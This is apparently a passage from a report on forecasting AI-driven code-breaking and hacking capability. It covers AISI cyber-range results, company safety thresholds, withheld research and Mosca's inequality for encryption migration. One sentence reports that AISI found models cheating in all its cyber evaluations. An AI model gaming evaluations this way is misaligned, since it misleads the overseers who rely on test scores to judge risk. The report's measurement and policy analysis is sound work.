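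*Extrapolating quantum factoring* includes a curve based on the assumption that quantum computers will break a 1,024-bit key in 2035. On that curve, they would have factored numbers of about 40 bits by 2025. The largest number they had actually factored by then without shortcuts was 15, which has 4 bits. This shortfall is weak evidence against 2035, because error correction makes it unlikely that the record will rise smoothly. The number of logical qubits, and how many operations they complete before failing, are better measures of progress.

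### AI test scores and simulated networks

AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, about a year before Claude weakened HAWK and sixteen months before Anthropic published the lattice algorithm. The medal was a public sign that AI was becoming good at mathematics, but nobody could tell from it which cryptographic system would be affected. The virology test had a different fault, because AI's high scores suggested that it would help beginners more than it did in the laboratory trial.

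Tests of hacking ability show how quickly such an indicator can move. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that an AI model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones. The hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

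| Reported | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
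| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | all 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

On The Last Ones, about a month passed between the first success and success in most attempts. The rise from three to six out of ten could be chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower for the first time, so it was probably better. Zero Energy had no such interval. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, and both later models succeeded in every run they finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median cost per success of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for its successor. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

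The change is abrupt partly because a long attack succeeds only if every step does. If each of 32 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time, but at 99 percent per step it succeeds about 72 percent of the time. A modest improvement in each step can therefore make a rare success routine. Counting completed steps gives more warning than counting full successes. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps without ever finishing, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

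A test with several difficulty levels shows a less sudden change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, found that the success rate on the company's hard challenges rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, labeled "Elite".

The Zero Energy result could mislead in either direction. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models' cyber safeguards were off. Cheating can also inflate scores, and AISI found it in all its cyber evaluations. On the other hand, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the Zero Energy test showed.

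Forecasts based on these tests went out of date almost as quickly as the tests did. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. The next two leading models exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so those tasks could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

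Real-world attacks rose a few months after the first success. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the surge in software fixes. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, about five months after the April test.

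The delay matches AISI's earlier estimate that freely downloadable models take four to seven months to catch up. But the test result may not have predicted these attacks. The NCSC said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new ability, so they may not have needed a model that could finish The Last Ones. AISI also cautioned that the usual delay might not apply to a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Even if the test result did predict the attacks, five months is enough time to install updates and restrict access, but not to rebuild a large network.

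### Controlled trials

Trials with people are the best check on whether a high test score matters in practice, but they are slow. Active Site's laboratory trial began in June 2025, and its results appeared eight months later. If researchers started a similar trial every six months, as METR proposes, results for a model released just after one began might take up to 14 months.

The trial showed that an earlier expectation was exaggerated, but it was too small to rule out a large benefit. A larger trial would mislead less often but would probably take longer to arrange.

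### Company thresholds

AI companies test models before release and compare the results with thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | helps people with basic training create known threats | enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the laboratory work without human help |
| Cyber | removes obstacles to carrying out attacks on a large scale | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carries out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal |
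| What it triggers | safeguards before release | safeguards during development as well |

Fortune (2026) describes the protections for a High model as tighter security, barriers to misuse and measures against unpredictable behaviour inside the company.

There was some warning before the cyber threshold was crossed. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in July 2026, then said it couldn't rule out that the forthcoming Astra model was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and AISI published supporting evidence three months later. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's interpretation of its own definition. In July, AI safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models might already have crossed the company's internal limits.

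Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, still appears to be current. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a separate framework for safety during training as unfinished.

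Anthropic's thresholds have changed more. Its earlier policy required stronger safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. That version listed cyber operations as a subject for investigation but set no formal threshold for them.

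Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The policy now centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. Outsiders will therefore probably learn more from the risk reports than from an announcement that a model has reached a level.

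Neither framework appears to have a threshold for cryptanalysis (code-breaking). A model that broke a cipher and used the break to attack a well-protected network might meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, but finding the mathematical weakness alone would not. The companies test for this ability, and in their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were increasing safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. That announcement came after their researchers had found such weaknesses, and a threshold set in advance might have prompted the safeguards earlier.

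### Withheld results and failed attempts

Laboratories found the first evidence of the lattice algorithm and of the weaknesses behind the December warnings through testing, but outsiders learned of it only when the companies or the government disclosed it. Before then, the only sign of the weaknesses available to outsiders was rumour among experts, and even someone who believed it couldn't have known which systems to replace. Rumours and hints can also reveal more than intended, as when DeBono recovered the title of the lattice paper from its fingerprint.

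Withholding results makes the other indicators less reliable too. Google's more efficient elliptic-curve method went unpublished for about ten months. If a requirement halves every 16 months and every result comes out ten months late, the latest published figure is about 1.5 times the true one. If publication stops altogether and research continues at the same pace, the last public figure will be nearly three times too high after two years. A forecaster who sees a series of estimates stop should extend the trend, at least for a while, instead of treating the last figure as current.

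Publishing only successes also distorts the picture. Reporting failed attempts and the effort behind them, as CIRG has asked laboratories to do, would help correct this. Suppose a laboratory announces that its models have broken two encryption schemes, but not how many they tried. If they tried three, Laplace's rule gives a 60 percent chance of breaking the next similar scheme. If they tried fifty, the chance is about 6 percent.

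The effort put into a failed search matters because a brief one is weak evidence of security. Suppose a scheme has a 20 percent chance of containing a weakness that a model could find, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it exists. One failed search lowers the 20 percent to about 11 percent, and four lower it to about 1.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and repeated searches by one model may miss the same weakness, so the real fall would probably be smaller. CIRG counted Anthropic's failed search for attacks on unstructured lattices, together with the supporting proofs, as "meaningful evidence" that these systems are secure.

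Reporting failed attacks can also expose weak systems. If a laboratory names every system that resisted attack, anyone can guess that the attacks worked on a widely used system missing from the list. The laboratory could reduce this risk by delaying the list until the owners of weak systems have replaced them, or by giving it to trusted reviewers first.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-runs the Global Risk Institute's survey, proposed a rule for deciding when to replace encryption without knowing exactly when it will fail. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the encryption. An organisation should act now if:

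x + y > z

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a foreign ministry has messages that must stay secret for ten years, and replacing its encryption will take four. The sum is 14. If the encryption is broken at the end of 2035, z is 9, and the ministry is five years late. An adversary who has been recording its traffic could read messages sent from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030 while they still need to be secret. It is already too late to protect the messages from 2026, and each year the ministry delays the replacement exposes another year of messages.

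The ministry should start now if a break could come at any time before the end of 2040, so it doesn't need a precise forecast. A break at the end of 2033 would expose seven years of messages, and one at the end of 2038 would expose two. Even Gershteyn and Alber's estimate of a 30 percent chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2040 is a large risk for diplomatic secrets. Waiting for a clearer sign would be a mistake, because few of the indicators give close to 14 years' notice.

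The tolerance for uncertainty depends on how long the data must stay secret, as these invented examples show:

| Data | Years of secrecy (x) | Years to migrate (y) | Start now if a break could come before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic archive | 25 | 8 | the end of 2059 |
| Foreign ministry's messages | 10 | 4 | the end of 2040 |
| Card payments | 0 | 2 | the end of 2028 |

Even Sevilla and Riedel's median date of early 2050 is soon enough to require action now for the archive. The forecast matters much more for card payments. A payment company that expects no break before 2035 has a few years to spare, but it would lose them if a new attack worked on ordinary computers.

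An organisation can shorten y, its migration time, even though it can't control z. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves about half a year to migrate. Older institutions will need much longer, partly because they have to find every device and program that uses the old encryption. CIRG recommends designing systems so that owners can replace one encryption scheme quickly without rebuilding everything around it. If that cut the ministry's next migration from four years to one, the ministry would need three years' less warning.
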